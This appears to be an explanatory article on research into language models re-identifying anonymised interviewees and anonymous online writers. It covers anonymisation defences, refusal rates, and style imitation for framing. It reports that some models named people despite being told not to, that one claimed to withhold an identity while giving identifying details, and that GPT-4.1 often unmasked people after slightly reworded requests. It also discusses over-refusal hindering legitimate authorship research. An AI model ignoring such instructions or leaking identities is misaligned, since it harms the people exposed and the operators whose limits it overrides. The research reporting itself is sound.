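People usually anonymise interviews by masking names, but at least one system still identified the person in 85% of interviews masked this way. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a mention of someone's role alongside a project and the years it took. Software that looks only for names misses these phrases.

The trained model was more selective. Wen and Li recorded what the successful systems searched for and used those records to train a small open model to recognize passages that reveal people's identities. The approach is promising because it learns from real attacks, but they haven't tested it on systems or groups of people that the training didn't cover.

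False details worked about as well as deletion and protected 44 of the 143 people from all twelve systems. The other 99 were each still named by at least one system. Some models' answers described the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name. Researchers may also be unwilling to publish interviews that contain invented facts, and a false detail could lead someone to an innocent person who fits it. For this reason, Wen and Li argue that tests of protections should count wrong names as well as right ones.

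*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method for anonymizing interviews that tries to keep them useful. A model first works out the main subject, then lists phrases that someone could search for. The method aims to keep the detail about the subject and make the rest more general. In an interview about how a hospital uses AI, this might mean keeping the speaker's complaint about the software but changing "a 40-bed hospital on an island" to "a small hospital". The method can't help much when the subject is itself the clue to who is speaking, as it was for the scientists who described their own research to Anthropic's interviewer.

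### When a model refuses

AI companies could have their models decline to name anonymous writers. Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the API, which programmers use to send requests directly to a model, and for 323 through Claude Code. Desai and colleagues also compared a plain question with their usual instructions through both routes, on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments.

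| Texts and question | API: names given | API: correct | Claude Code: names given | Claude Code: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, plain question | 294 | 128 | 64 | 47 |
| Reviews, usual instructions | 442 | 134 | 184 | 97 |
| Reddit, plain question | 296 | 157 | 34 | 22 |
| Reddit, usual instructions | 480 | 181 | 291 | 145 |

When Fable 5.2 refused, its most common stated reason was the harm of naming the wrong person, and refusals did prevent many mistakes. On reviews with the plain question, it gave 166 wrong names and 128 right ones through the API, compared with 17 wrong and 47 right through Claude Code. The researchers had replaced Claude Code's standard instructions with their own and turned off its tools, so neither the standard instructions nor the tools explain the difference.

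The refusals give an anonymous writer little protection, because an investigator can reword the request or use another model. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 typically refused only openly worded requests to unmask someone, and often proceeded after slight rewording. People can also run open models on their own computers, where no company can block a request. Refusing too readily can also hinder legitimate research, since a historian who asks who wrote an unsigned Victorian essay is making almost the same request.

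A business that offers a chatbot to the public can also instruct it not to identify people. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, the largest drop in their tests. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting never named the right person, while GPT-5 Mini at its lowest still did so in 58% of interviews.

Across the twelve systems, 727 of 1,716 responses named someone despite being instructed not to, and only about 370 of those included the right person. Of the responses that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in detail. In one, the system wrote that it was withholding the person's identity but gave their field, two institutions and an unusual job title. In 37% of the responses without a name, the search had already retrieved the name, so anyone with access to the search records could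 read it.

### Why deleting old posts doesn't help much

Deleting old posts from Reddit doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, because the model recognises a writer from its weights and doesn't look up the posts. Later models may also train on copies saved before the deletion.

Deleting web pages can still help against web search. Wen and Li took interviews in which two Chinese models had named the right person and reran them without web access. Where the models had originally guessed the name before any search result contained it, they still named about 80% of the people. Where the name had first appeared in search results, the two models named only 25% and 18%. People in the second group could gain a lot by taking pages down, if nobody has copied them.

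The GDPR gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said companies can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, so this right may sometimes extend to models. But developers have no reliable way to remove one person's influence from a trained model, and retraining it would be very expensive.

### Imitating a writer

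A model that recognises a writer can sometimes also imitate them. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. They then showed Opus 5.5 each comment and asked who had written it. It attributed at least one imitation to the intended user for 74 of the 166 users (45%) whom it had rated familiar and had already identified from real comments. It did so for nine of the 219 users it had rated familiar but hadn't identified, and for none of the 149 it had neither rated familiar nor identified.

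This test is limited because the same model wrote and judged the comments, and it may have recognised its own caricature of each user. The user's friends might not have believed the imitation. Older models were probably worse at this. In *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025), which Desai and colleagues cite, models such as GPT-4o struggled to imitate ordinary people's style from a few samples.

Language models that can imitate a person's style make it easier to frame that person as the author of a text. Suppose someone has a model write a racist comment in the style of a well-known forum member and posts it from a new account. A reader who asks a model who wrote it may get that member's name. The forger could also generate many versions and post one that a model attributes to the member. The member would struggle to rebut the accusation from the text alone, because the style does match. The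 forum's login records would be better evidence.
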